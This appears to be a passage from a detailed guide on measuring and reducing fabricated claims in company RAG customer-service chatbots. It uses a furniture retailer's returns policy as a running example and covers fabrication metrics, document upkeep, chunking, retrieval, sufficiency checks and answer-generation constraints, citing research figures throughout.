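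Contradictions are the easiest fabrications to recognize, but a company that counted only those would probably miss many unsupported additions, such as the full refund. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems on legal questions. One system built on GPT-5 had an unsupported or contradicted claim in 36.2% of its answers about European data protection law, but a contradicted claim in only 5.3%. The comparison is rough, because some systems had a higher rate for contradictions alone than for both kinds together, which couldn't happen if both counts used the same labels.

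Some fabrications are correct facts applied to the wrong person or product. "You have 30 days" is right for a sofa from stock and wrong for one made to order. The false specialist titles at the German beauty clinic may have arisen this way. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from ByteDance, groups this error with invented details in a category for misused search results, which makes up 321 of the 1,000 cases in its hallucination test. A reviewer who only checks that "30 days" appears in the sources will miss this error, so the rule should require that the source support the claim about this product and this customer.

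An invented promise commits the company to something that nobody authorized. Gao and colleagues call this overcommitting and define it as promising outcomes, timelines or policy exceptions that the company can't guarantee. "We'll make an exception for you" and the Toronto car dealer's offer are both examples. The source has to authorize the promise itself and contain any figure in it. Gao and colleagues score such promises as business risks, separately from hallucinations, so their hallucination rate leaves them out. A company should include them in its count of fabrications.

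The assistant may also claim to have done something it hasn't. A customer who believes a false "I have refunded you" will stop asking for her money. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of errors by assistants that can operate other software, has a separate category for actions and abilities that no available tool can supply, such as an offer to book something when the assistant has no booking tool. No policy document can support a claim that an action was taken. For a refund, the evidence has to be the payment system's record, and if that system returned an error, the claim contradicts the record.

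A claim can fit more than one of these descriptions. When people checked the labels in *ToolHACE*, they usually agreed on which words were at fault but differed on how to classify the fault. This disagreement is harmless if the requirement limits fabrications as a whole, and the labels still help in finding the cause.

### What needs a source and what doesn't

Jacovi and colleagues exempt greetings, questions, opinions and disclaimers from needing a source, so a chatbot can say "I'm sorry to hear that" or ask "Is your sofa made to order?" without one. A company needs a narrower exemption because a question can imply a claim. For example, "Shall I book your free collection?" implies that collection is free. Rashkin and colleagues left such presuppositions for later work, but the retailer can't postpone them and should have reviewers check them.

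A company should also treat opinions about its own goods as claims. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for finding unsupported wording, includes terms such as "friendly" and "popular" when the source doesn't back them. When a shop calls something "our most popular sofa", it is making a statement about sales that someone could check. *TriQua* (2026) offers a workable rule, which is to extract anything that an outside fact-checker could in theory verify as true or false.

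The conversation can be a source for some facts. *HalluDetect* (2025), which examines a legal chatbot, tells reviewers to take the chat history into account as additional factual information. A retailer's assistant may rely on a customer's statement that her sofa was made to order, but not on her statement that collection is free, because the retailer sets the fee. The assistant's own earlier messages don't count as a source either, because one fabrication could then be used to support another.

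A paraphrase is fine if it keeps the meaning. "We'll pick it up for £45" needs no more support than the original wording. "We never take back made-to-order furniture" goes too far, because rules other than the returns policy may apply to a sofa that arrives broken. *SHAM-Bench* describes this kind of error as overextending the source without inventing a wholly new fact.

Inferences from a source are harder to judge. Rashkin and colleagues accept some arithmetic and some reasoning over several passages, but reviewers may find one of their examples difficult. In it, a source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the answer gives 558 minutes for the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all the times are for the theatrical editions. The strictest instructions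 that Jacovi and colleagues tested allow outside knowledge only when it is "truly trivial".

The retailer can adopt a similar rule and treat an inference as grounded if every premise is in the sources or in what the customer has said, and any reader would accept the remaining step. The assistant may then conclude that the returns policy doesn't cover this customer's sofa. It may not tell another customer that she has until April 2 to return a chair delivered on March 3. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the 30 days run from delivery, and the retailer's sources don't specify whether they run from delivery or purchase.

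An omission normally makes an answer incomplete, not fabricated. Ivanov and colleagues put omissions in a separate category, and Min and colleagues don't penalize them. But Rashkin and colleagues fail an answer that misleads because it lacks important context, and the retailer should do the same. For example, "You can return furniture within 30 days" repeats the policy almost word for word, but as a reply to a customer with a made-to-order sofa, it wrongly implies that she can return it. Reviewers should label it a fabrication. If the assistant tells the owner of a stock chair about the 30 days but leaves out the £45 charge, the answer is only incomplete. It becomes a fabrication if she asked about costs and the wording suggests that there are none.

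Reviewers should check each answer against the documents in force when the assistant sent it. If a claim repeats an outdated page that was still in force, they should count it separately as a source error. Gao and colleagues treat outdated information as hallucination, so their rate wouldn't be comparable with the retailer's. The retailer also has to keep dated copies of its sources, as LinkedIn does, so that reviewers can later tell what information the assistant had. If two current documents conflict, the rules should specify which one prevails.

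### Ranking fabrications by the harm they can do

Severity scales often measure how false a claim is. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of AI tools that answer questions about documents, used a scale from "mild", for doubtful details added to correct information, to "alarming", for fundamentally distorted or completely fabricated content. On such a scale, the entirely invented founding date could rank as more severe than the free collection added to an otherwise correct answer, even though only the collection costs anyone £45. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* points out that categories like these describe the text, while the harm depends on what the reader does with it.

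A company should therefore rank fabrications by what a customer could lose by acting on them. Those about money, safety, credentials and legal rights belong at the top. For the furniture retailer, these include false claims about prices and refunds, the weight a bunk bed can bear, the qualifications of an electrician it sends, and the terms of a guarantee. Claims that mostly waste a customer's time, such as wrong opening hours, come next, and claims about company history and praise come last. Four of the five claims about the sofa belong in the top group. Ranking by subject is cruder than estimating the loss in each case, but reviewers are more likely to agree on whether a claim is about money than on how much a customer might lose.

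The ranking is of little use if the company then combines it with other scores into a single average. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) sorts results into four bands, from critical to minor, but for monitoring it also combines eight scores into a weighted sum in which hallucination has a weight of 0.20. An answer with the worst possible hallucination score and full marks for everything else would still get 80%. That may be acceptable for tracking general quality, but serious fabrications need a separate limit, because good writing doesn't help a customer who has been told about an invented refund.

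### Counting claims, answers or conversations

Suppose the retailer reviews 1,000 answers from 400 conversations, with five claims in each answer. It finds 20 fabricated claims in 8 answers from 6 conversations.

| Unit | With a fabrication | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20 | 5,000 | 0.4% |
| Answers | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Conversations | 6 | 400 | 1.5% |

All three rates are correct, and the highest is nearly four times the lowest. A vendor could advertise 0.4% and a critic could object that the true figure is 1.5%, even if they agreed on every label.

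It is tempting to calculate one rate from another. If each claim has a probability p of being fabricated, the chance that all k claims in an answer are sound is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one fabrication is

1 − (1 − p)^k = 1 − 0.996^5 ≈ 2%

That would be about 20 answers in 1,000, but the reviewers found 8. The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one fabrication in an answer makes another no more likely. In practice, they tend to occur together. Once the assistant had wrongly accepted that the customer could return her sofa, it added a deadline, a refund and a collection. The 20 fabricated claims averaged 2.5 per affected answer, whereas independent errors would almost all have been in different answers.

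In the study by Das and colleagues, a system combining keyword search with GPT-5 averaged 17.9 claims per answer on the data protection questions. Its hallucination rate was 1.5% by claims and 20.1% by answers, so the same output can sound excellent or alarming depending on which rate is reported. The researchers' tally comes to 51 faulty claims in 30 of 149 answers. If those claims had been scattered at random over answers of equal length, they would have affected about 43 answers.

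Answer length also distorts comparisons between systems. Another system in the study, which used GPT-4 and a different search method, also had faulty claims in 20.1% of its answers, but its rate by claims was 3.0%, twice as high. It made only 6.9 claims per answer, so the faulty ones were a larger share of the total. If a company set its limit by claims, an assistant could meet that limit more easily by padding its answers with safe facts.

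The share of answers that contain a fabrication is the best main figure for a requirement. It doesn't depend on how finely reviewers split a sentence into claims, and it corresponds to the escape rate, the share of all answers that reach customers with a fabrication in them. The share of conversations with a fabrication is closer to what a customer experiences and should be reported alongside it. Even that understates the share of customers affected if people come back. In LinkedIn's two-week trial, users averaged 1.26 conversations for general questions and 1.53 for cancellations. The share of claims that are fabricated is mainly useful to the people repairing the system.

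### Setting both limits at once

A rule that only forbids fabrication encourages evasive answers. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell and gets the reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this reply, but the reply doesn't give the reasons. Their benchmark counts such replies as inaccurate, which lowered models' scores by 1% to 5%.

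*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer to a question about an image as accurate only if it includes the essential facts and contradicts nothing. GPT-5 mini avoided contradictions most often, in 65.1% of its answers, but met both conditions in only 41.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted something more often but met both conditions in 46.9% of its answers, because it left out fewer essential facts.

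*K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) classifies a needless refusal as a type of hallucination. It is clearer for a company to count refusals separately, because a false promise may cost a customer the price of a sofa, while being passed to a member of staff takes a few minutes. The requirement can then set a minimum for coverage, the share of questions the chatbot answers.

That minimum must be lower than the share of questions that the sources can answer. If the retailer's documents cover 85% of what customers ask, an assistant with a 90% target would have to guess at some answers. The coverage an assistant must give up to reach a given fabrication rate depends on its design, so the figures below are only examples. An assistant would fail this requirement if 8 of every 1,000 answers contained fabrications, however many questions it answered, or if it declined every question.

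1. A fabrication is any claim about the company, its people, products, terms or actions that no approved source in force at the time of the answer supports. Only a system record can support a claim that the assistant has done something. Reviewers follow the company's written rules on splitting, inference, omission and conflicting sources.
2. In each quarter, at most 1 in 1,000 answers sent to customers may contain a fabrication, and at most 1 in 10,000 may contain one about money, safety, credentials or legal rights.
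3. In the same quarter, the assistant must answer at least 75% of all customer questions. A reply that avoids the question counts as declining.
4. The company measures both limits on the same conversations, and the assistant passes only if it meets both.

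## Preparing the sources and finding the right passage

A limit of one fabrication in 1,000 answers means little until the company has decided which documents its assistant may rely on. For example, the returns deadline may appear on the website, in a PDF for store staff, in an old blog post and in a support agent's years-old saved reply, and the four may not agree. Someone has to resolve any conflicts before a search program can help.

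Published figures on how many errors start with the documents or the search are rough. In *Mind the Goal*, Piskala, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted 427 failed requests to an assistant for Amazon's employees by cause. They attributed 164 to failed retrieval and 70 to incorrect retrieval, which together make up 55%. Their list of causes doesn't include wrong or outdated documents, and they warn that their method may miss hallucinations. Cho and colleagues report that experts examined 434 faulty answers from a deployed Korean financial assistant and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. The other 210 had faults such as outdated reference documents or a need for trimming, so outdated documents explain at most about half of the faulty answers.

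*What are AI hallucinations?* (2026), an article by the vendor My AskAI, attributes most company-reported "hallucinations" to outdated or wrong documents. It gives no figures, and My AskAI has an interest in this explanation because it sells the software while its customers write the documents.

### Choosing the documents and keeping them current

The work starts with collecting customers' questions from past chats and emails. Someone then finds the document that answers each question and notes who in the company has the authority to decide the matter. Those documents become the approved sources. Old support conversations make poor sources, although some products, including My AskAI's, can search them. If an agent once waived the furniture retailer's £45 collection fee because a sofa arrived late, the assistant may find that message and offer free collection to everyone.

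Every approved document needs an owner, who is responsible for its content, and an expiry date, after which the search excludes it unless the owner renews it. The drawback is that if the owner of the guarantee page forgets to renew it, the assistant will have to decline questions about guarantees. But staff will notice that quickly, because those customers will come to them, while a wrong guarantee can stay online for months. A page about a summer sale should expire with the sale, and terms that rarely change can run for a year.

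The next job is to remove contradictions, which is tedious by hand. *Policy Central* (2026) describes software that looks for them in a police department's policies, where about 84 documents make 3,486 pairs to compare. In one of its two methods, a language model rewrites a document as a list of single-sentence requirements, each linked to its original passage, and the program checks them against sections of another document. Any requirement the model overlooks is never checked, so finding no contradictions doesn't prove that there are none. A retailer can avoid much of this work by keeping each fact in one place. If only the returns page gives the £45 fee and other pages link to it, there is no second copy to go out of date.

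Old versions of a document must be removed from the search as soon as new ones take effect. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, replaced the right answer in passages with a plausible wrong one and mixed each altered passage with four that had no answer. Small models instructed to decline did so reliably when the answer was missing, but not when a passage gave a wrong one. An outdated returns page poses the same problem because it is fluent and on topic but wrong.

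Wang and colleagues explain that LinkedIn's support assistant uses dated snapshots of its documents. Each refresh creates a new snapshot, and the assistant searches only the latest, while older ones are kept for audits. The team had also prepared for a bad refresh, so when faulty content got into the index, they redirected questions to a collection they knew was safe. Recovery took minutes instead of the hours needed to rebuild the index.

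Owners should also replace vague wording. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models short reference texts and told them to answer only from those. Most of the remaining errors were overstatements. For example, one text gave 6.5 as the English score that most university programmes require, and a model replied that the required score was 6.5. A returns page that covers "most furniture" could lead to the same mistake, so it should list the furniture it excludes.

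### Writing down what the company doesn't do

Companies seldom document what they don't offer. A customer may ask whether the retailer will take away her old sofa when it delivers the new one. If no document mentions this, the assistant may invent a removal service, or it may say there isn't one because it found no mention of it. Both replies are fabrications under the definition used here, because a negative claim also needs a source.

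In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) observed both errors with questions about the video game Minecraft. They collected pages from the game's wiki as of March 2025 and asked about features that later pages described. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the older pages covered only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Llama 3.3 70B, answering without any passages, made up the figure 8. Qwen3 32B had the passages and replied that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would therefore give 0 points. Only Gemma 4 31B pointed out that the text didn't contain the answer.

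Passages that cover an item's general category but not the item itself can be worse than no passages at all. *CLADE* (2026) varied whether passages named the exact item, only its family or neither, and examined how such partial evidence leads a model to guess when it would otherwise decline. The German beauty clinic's website had this weakness. It advertised other doctors' specialist titles but apparently contained nothing on whether the two directors held one. A sentence stating that they did not would have given the search a correct passage to find.

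The retailer can find its negative facts by going through the list of customers' questions and writing down each "no": services it doesn't offer, places it doesn't deliver to, goods it won't take back, and qualifications its fitters don't hold. It is often quicker to state that a list is complete. Adding "only" to "We deliver to England, Scotland and Wales" makes it clear that the retailer doesn't deliver to Northern Ireland or anywhere else. Negative facts also go out of date, for instance when deliveries to Belfast begin, so they too need owners and expiry dates.

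### Keeping a rule together with its exception

Once the documents are in order, a program splits them into passages, which can undo some of the work of preparing them. Many programs cut at a fixed length. Thakur and colleagues used passages of about 1,500 characters, and *Policy Central* used passages of about 600 tokens, the words and word pieces that a model reads.

Suppose the retailer's returns page begins, "You can return furniture within 30 days. Collection costs £45." Several paragraphs on packing and booking follow, and the page ends with "Exceptions: the above does not apply to made-to-order goods." Splitting the page at 1,500 characters puts the rule and the exception in different passages. A customer then writes, "I don't like the green velvet corner sofa I ordered. Can I send it back?" The search finds the rule easily but ranks the exception low, because that passage mentions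 neither sofas nor returns, and "the above" refers to a rule that is now in another passage.

The assistant replies that she can return the sofa within 30 days and that collection costs £45. Both statements match the retrieved passage, but the retailer made this sofa to order, so the 30-day claim is a fabrication. A checker that reads only the retrieved passages would accept it.

The same failure occurs in legal texts. *CA-RAG* (2026), a study of drafting privacy and compliance documents, found that ordinary retrieval often returned general data-sharing policies but missed the safeguards that apply when data goes to third parties. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) includes incomplete passages among the cases in which a model should decline to answer. A model can do this only if it can tell that something is missing, as when a table breaks off halfway, but a sentence like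 "You can return furniture within 30 days" looks complete even when its exceptions are missing.

The easiest repair is to rewrite the rule as "You can return furniture within 30 days, unless we made it to order." The rule and its exception are then in the same sentence, and hardly any program would separate them. This also helps customers who read the page themselves.

For longer documents, the program should split along headings and clauses. *AI-Voyager* (2026), a system for questions about AI legislation, does this to keep headings, nested clauses and qualifications together. It doesn't split where the meaning changes, because that takes more computation and earlier research found no consistent benefit. *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning* (2026) cites several studies in which splitting along logical boundaries improved both search and answers. Many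 programs also repeat the end of one passage at the start of the next, but that wouldn't have included an exception several paragraphs away.

Some exceptions have to stay on another page because several rules share them. *Think Inside the Chunk* (2026) describes a program that detects references to other paragraphs and tables in a United Nations vehicle regulation and stores them with each passage. When the search finds a passage, the program can also retrieve the text that passage depends on. It follows at most 50 links from any passage, since a heavily cross-referenced regulation could otherwise fill the prompt.

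The retailer's assistant still needs the order record, which shows whether the green velvet sofa was made to order. The returns policy doesn't contain that fact, and the customer didn't mention it and may not know it. With the rewritten rule and the record in the prompt, the assistant can reply that the retailer made her sofa to order, so the 30-day returns policy doesn't cover it.

### Searching, reranking and filtering

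An embedding search copes better with customers' varied wording, but it may confuse the product code "HX-204" with a similar one, while a keyword search finds the exact code. Many systems therefore run both and combine the results. Thakur and colleagues use a common method called reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each passage d the score

score(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank(d))

with the sum running over the two result lists. The customary constant 60 keeps a single first place from deciding the outcome. A passage that comes second in both lists scores 2/62, or 0.032. One that comes first in the keyword list and 40th in the other scores 1/61 + 1/100, or 0.026, and ranks lower. The method uses only ranks because the two searches measure similarity on different scales.

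A reranker, a model that reads the question and a passage together, can then reorder the best few dozen passages. An embedding search instead uses passage embeddings computed before the question was asked. Răduță and colleagues use a reranker to move relevant passages above merely similar ones. For the velvet sofa, it should place the returns rule above a page on cleaning velvet. It can't recover a passage that both searches missed.

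Filters exclude passages that cover the wrong case, however similar they look. In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), a search for AI policies enacted by Virginia returned a bill from West Virginia. Training the search on examples made such mistakes less common, but a filter on the state would have excluded this bill. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* lists wrong product versions and outdated policies among the common retrieval errors in company systems. LinkedIn tags every document with its product, language region and snapshot date so that the search can exclude documents that don't match.

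A retailer would tag each page with its product, its country and the dates when it applies. The values used to filter pages for a customer's question should come from her account or order where possible, because a model that guesses her country from her spelling will sometimes be wrong. A wrong tag on a page also hides it completely from searches that should find it, so the page's owner should check the tags along with the text.

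Extra searches can make a chatbot more likely to answer questions it should decline. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models, some of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, on 300 questions whose answers weren't in the collection. With one search that returned five passages, the models correctly declined 56.4% of the time on average. When a model could search up to two more times, the rate fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions barely rose, from 68.5% to 69.3%. Combining a reranker with automatic rewriting of the question also made all 12 models tested that way decline less often.

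One example suggests why a company should test changes to its search on questions its sources can't answer as well as on those they can. When asked about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, GPT-OSS 120B declined to answer after one search. After searching further, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and based its answer on that. A better search finds more of the right passages when they exist, but when they don't, it finds more passages similar enough to mislead the chatbot.

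### Prices, stock and orders

Documents work well for rules that apply to everyone and seldom change. Prices change too often to keep in documents, and an order's status applies to only one customer. The company already keeps both in a database, so the assistant should get such facts through a live call. The model requests the record, an ordinary program looks it up, and the result goes into the prompt with any retrieved passages. The program should identify the customer by her login, so that nobody can read another customer's order by typing its number.

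| Customer's question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| What does this sofa cost today? | Price database |
| Can I have it by Friday? | Stock and delivery systems |
| Has my refund gone through? | Payment system |
| Is my sofa made to order? | Order record |
| Can I return made-to-order furniture? | Returns policy |

If the retailer rebuilds its search index once a week and prices can change at any time, an old price stays in the index for three and a half days on average. Rebuilding more often shortens this delay, and looking up the price in the database when a customer asks removes it. If the database is wrong, the assistant will repeat the error.

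The retailer should also remove prices from the indexed text. Otherwise, a blog post with "sofas from £949" could be confused with current data; for example, an old "sofas from £899" may reach the prompt beside the current price of £949, and the model may give the wrong one. If the call to fetch the current price fails, the assistant should decline to give a price, even if an old page contains one. Even when the call succeeds, the model may report the result incorrectly, so the answer still needs checking.

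### Knowing whether the passages are enough

A search normally returns its best matches even when none of them contains the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google, proposed a test for this. The passages are sufficient if the question has a plausible answer given the information in them, and insufficient if that information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

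*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the difference with the question of which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its code. A passage that places the room at the physics laboratory CERN is sufficient, while one that only explains what a 404 error means and why it occurs is highly relevant but insufficient.

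A program can run the test before the assistant writes anything, because the test doesn't require knowing the right answer. But it doesn't check whether the passages are true, so it can't make up for badly kept documents. An outdated returns page passes, and so does the returns rule without its exception, since "within 30 days" is a plausible answer to the customer with the velvet sofa.

Joren and colleagues automated this check with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. It read the question and the passages, listed what one would have to establish to answer, including hidden assumptions, and then judged whether the passages were sufficient. It agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases. People had judged the passages insufficient in 52 of those cases, which the models of the time handled as follows.

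| Model (2024) | Wrong answer | Declined | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |

These figures are now out of date, and with 52 cases, each answer changes a rate by about two percentage points. Rashtchian and Juan report that in larger tests, Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no passages and 66.1% wrongly when given passages without enough information to answer. The two rates don't cover the same set of questions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that related text makes a model more likely to guess.

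Later studies found that many models still answer when they should decline. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 fairly small open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of such questions, and some also refused many questions they could have answered, up to 29.7%. The Minecraft study included larger and newer models and found no significant link between how often a model declined and its size or release date. In that study, models declined only 17.1% of the time without retrieval and more often with it, so added text doesn't always encourage guessing.

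Finished products also differ widely in how often they answer questions their documents don't cover. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), Do Rosario, Younes and Pires ran 54 trials with such questions. Google's Gemini product answered 53, OpenAI's 12 and CustomGPT.ai's 9. Do Rosario runs CustomGPT.ai, so this is a vendor comparing its own product with its competitors'. The paper's explanation, that the products follow different policies on when to answer, is still plausible. In Mohammadi's small test, Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of unsupported answers to uncovered parts of questions fell from 71% to zero when it was told, in one sentence, to keep to the material and admit gaps.

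A separate check can test whether the passages are sufficient before the chatbot answers, so the system doesn't have to rely on the answering model to decline when they aren't. Chen and colleagues built such a check from three small programs, which test whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates the passages as sufficient together. Given one sufficient and one insufficient set of passages, the combined check ranked the sufficient set higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model and 50% for chance. It took 36.5 milliseconds per question. It still ranked about one pair in six incorrectly, so it can't be the only safeguard.

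Companies can easily overestimate such a check if they test it with unrelated questions. Chen and colleagues found that counting shared words told answerable questions from unrelated ones 99.3% of the time, but the figure was only 57.3% when people had written the unanswerable questions about the same passage. The retailer should therefore leave out unrelated questions and test with ones like "Does the 30 days start on delivery?", which sound as if the returns page should answer them.

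When the check finds a gap, the system can search again or decline to answer. In *S2G-RAG* (2026), a model lists the missing facts so that the next search can look for them. For the retailer, "start date of the return period" is a better search query than the customer's original wording. Given the Minecraft results, the system should run only a few further searches and apply the same check to whatever they find.

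### Tracing a failure to its cause

When a question goes unanswered, a document may be missing or the search may have overlooked it, and different people fix those two problems. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart in a support assistant for the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory. The sufficiency test is applied first to the passages the assistant received, and then to the results of a much wider search of the whole collection.

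| Retrieved passages | Whole collection | Where to look for the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Sufficient | Instructions or model |
| Insufficient | Sufficient | Search |
| Insufficient | Insufficient | Documents |

The test program doesn't receive the assistant's answer, so a badly written reply can't make good passages look insufficient. For complicated questions, the program lists the essential facts and checks the collection for each one. Each fault then goes to the team responsible, so reports of missing documents go to the people who maintain the collection.

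Jiang and colleagues reduced the share of unexplained failures from 41.4% to 14.2% across 2,174 exchanges. After improvements, the program agreed with experts in 123 of 150 cases. In controlled trials, changing documents and instructions based on these diagnoses improved answers, but none of the document changes had yet reached the live assistant.

The velvet sofa case would look like a success in this table's first column, because the rule seems sufficient without its exception. Another measure from Jiang and colleagues could reveal the missing exception. They run a new search for evidence on each claim in the finished answer and compare the results with what the assistant originally received. A search for whether customers can return a made-to-order sofa is much more likely to find the sentence about made-to-order goods.

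## Writing the answer, or declining to

Once the search has found the right passage, someone has to decide how much of the reply the model may write. The options range from having it pick an answer that an employee has already approved to letting it read the passages and write a reply without restriction. Tighter limits give the model fewer ways to invent facts, but they leave more customers without a useful answer.

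### How much the model may write

Suppose a customer asks the furniture retailer what it costs to have a chair collected.

| Method | The reply | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approved answer | A stored text about collection, word for word | The text answers a different question |
| Quotation | The sentence "Collection costs £45" from the returns page | The quoted sentence omits an exception |
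| Template | "Collecting your [item] costs [fee]", filled in from a database | The model picks the wrong template or item |
| Free text with citations | The model's own wording, with a link to the returns page | The linked page doesn't support the wording |
| Free text | The model's own wording | Any kind of fabrication |

When a chatbot can only send approved answers, the model writes nothing, so it can't make up a fee. But an employee has to write every answer in advance, and the answers can't adapt to a customer's circumstances. A customer who asks about collecting a chair and repairing a lamp in one message will get an answer about only one of them, or no answer.

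Quotation needs less preparation because the company has already written its documents. The model selects a sentence, and an ordinary program checks that exactly the same text appears in the source, so an altered fee would be caught. But some questions can't be answered with a single sentence. The customer with the velvet sofa would receive one sentence from the returns policy and another from her order record, and would have to draw the conclusion herself.

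Templates suit facts that change often. The model chooses the template and identifies the item, and a program inserts a price such as £45, so the model never writes a number. But someone has to write a template for each kind of question, and the reply will be slightly wrong when a customer asks for something the template doesn't quite cover.

A model that writes freely can combine passages and respond to what the customer said. Citations make its fabrications easier to find, though they don't prevent them by themselves. A program can easily confirm that a cited page was among those retrieved, but it's much harder to judge whether the page supports the sentence. Since Naboulsi's experiments suggest that asking for citations can lead models to invent them, the program should at least reject any citation to a page the model wasn't given.

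The retailer can use different methods for different subjects, such as templates for prices and refunds, approved answers for guarantees and fitters' qualifications, and free text for advice on cleaning velvet. This puts the strictest methods where a fabrication would harm the customer most. The system then has to identify the subject of each question, and it should apply the stricter method when a message covers two subjects.

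### Matching questions to approved answers

In *RAL2M*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that sends only approved answers. They designed it for fields such as finance and health care, where regulators require people to validate what a service tells its customers.

The system stores question-answer pairs that people have verified. When a customer writes, an embedding search finds the stored question closest to hers. Five small language models then read her question, the stored pair and supporting documents, and each votes yes or no on whether the stored answer fully resolves her question. A program turns the votes into a probability that it does. If the probability is above 0.5, the customer gets the stored answer word for word. Otherwise, she gets a fixed reply such as "I don't know".

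The models can still accept the wrong pair, an error the paper calls "judgment hallucination". Counting votes is a weak defense against it, because some of the models tend to make the same mistakes and each is better at some questions than at others. The researchers therefore trained a program to estimate how competent each model is on the question at hand. It uses the formula

P(y, Z | s, e) ∝ exp(−(Φ + Λ + Ψ))

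where y is the verdict, Z the competence of each model, s the votes and e the embedding of the customer's question. Φ covers the competence to expect from the wording of the question, Λ how well that competence fits each vote, and Ψ how well the verdict fits the weighted votes as a group. The smaller the sum, the more probable the verdict. In the paper's simplified example, two models accept a pair and a third rejects it. The program puts their competence at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and arrives at a 15% probability of a match, so the system declines although the majority voted yes.

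For the main test, Hong and colleagues took 10,020 pairs from five public collections and generated 82,606 customer questions. Half were rewordings of a stored question. The others were near misses that the system should decline, such as a question about inheritance law that leaves out the country. The team trained on 70% of the questions and tested on the rest.

| How the system decided | Wrong pairs accepted | Right pairs accepted |
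|---|---|---|
| Similarity of at least 0.85 | 38.3% | about 42% |
| GPT-5 alone | 61.3% | about 78% |
| Majority of five models | 49.2% | about 73% |
| Debate between two models | 1.1% | about 7% |
| Trained combination | 13.9% | about 56% |

(The last column isn't in the paper but follows from its precision and F1 scores.)

In the debate, one model wrote arguments for and against each pair, and another model decided. This nearly eliminated wrong answers, but only by rejecting about 93% of the right ones. A test that counted only wrong answers would have ranked the debate first by a wide margin. The trained combination best balanced rejecting wrong answers with accepting right ones, but it still accepted about one in seven of the wrong pairs.

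These error rates probably overstate the harm to customers. For example, one stored answer gives a dancer's average annual salary as $30,683, and the benchmark counts it as an error to send this to someone who asks what a typical *professional* dancer is paid. The votes also came from five small models from 2024, and better models might judge more accurately.

The system did much better in a second test, on 2,000 realistic questions about insurance and other financial services in Chinese. Fourteen experts had verified its stored pairs, which numbered more than 50,000. The trained combination was right 95% of the time, compared with 83% for a simple similarity threshold and 80% for a majority vote. Its rounded scores imply that around 4% of the answers it sent belonged to a different question.

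The method depends on a complete and correct set of answers, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. Customers get a refusal whenever nobody has written the answer, and every new product or rule requires new answers. The program that combines the votes also needs labeled examples. When trained on 5,756 questions, it accepted 47.8% of wrong pairs, hardly better than a majority vote. Hong and colleagues expect that a company working in a single field would need far fewer examples than their benchmark did.

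They also describe the system as having zero "generation hallucination", which is true in that no model writes the text a customer reads. But an approved answer can still be false if the system sends it to the wrong customer, for example when the owner of a made-to-order sofa gets the 30-day rule.

### What an instruction can do

Companies that let the model write freely usually rely on instructions in the prompt. The furniture retailer might tell its assistant to answer only from the supplied passages and to say so when they don't contain the answer. It might also tell the assistant to correct a customer's false assumption before answering, and not to offer any discount, deadline or exception that isn't in the passages. If a customer asks when the free collection van will come, the assistant should first tell her that collection costs £45.

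Such instructions can make a large difference. In Mohammadi's small test, a one-sentence instruction eliminated one model's unsupported answers to questions that the text it was given didn't cover. But an instruction is just more text in the prompt. It makes some answers more likely and others less likely, but unlike a rule in an ordinary program, it can't exclude any.

Models can add unsupported claims even when clearly told not to. The software vendor Vectara runs a public leaderboard whose prompt tells each model to summarize a passage using only the information in it, and adds "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." When Vectara introduced the current version of the test, the best model still added something unsupported in 3.3% of its summaries, and several leading models did so in more than 10%. Anthropic's guide recommends letting the model admit that it doesn't know, having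 it quote its sources and making it retract claims it can't support. *How to measure and control AI hallucinations in customer support* (Bejgui, 2026) quotes the guide's warning that these techniques "don't eliminate [hallucinations] entirely".

Instructions can also conflict. If a prompt includes an instruction to decline when the passages don't contain the answer and another to "always offer the customer a solution", the second encourages the assistant to guess. Someone should check the prompt for such lines, which often come from a different department.

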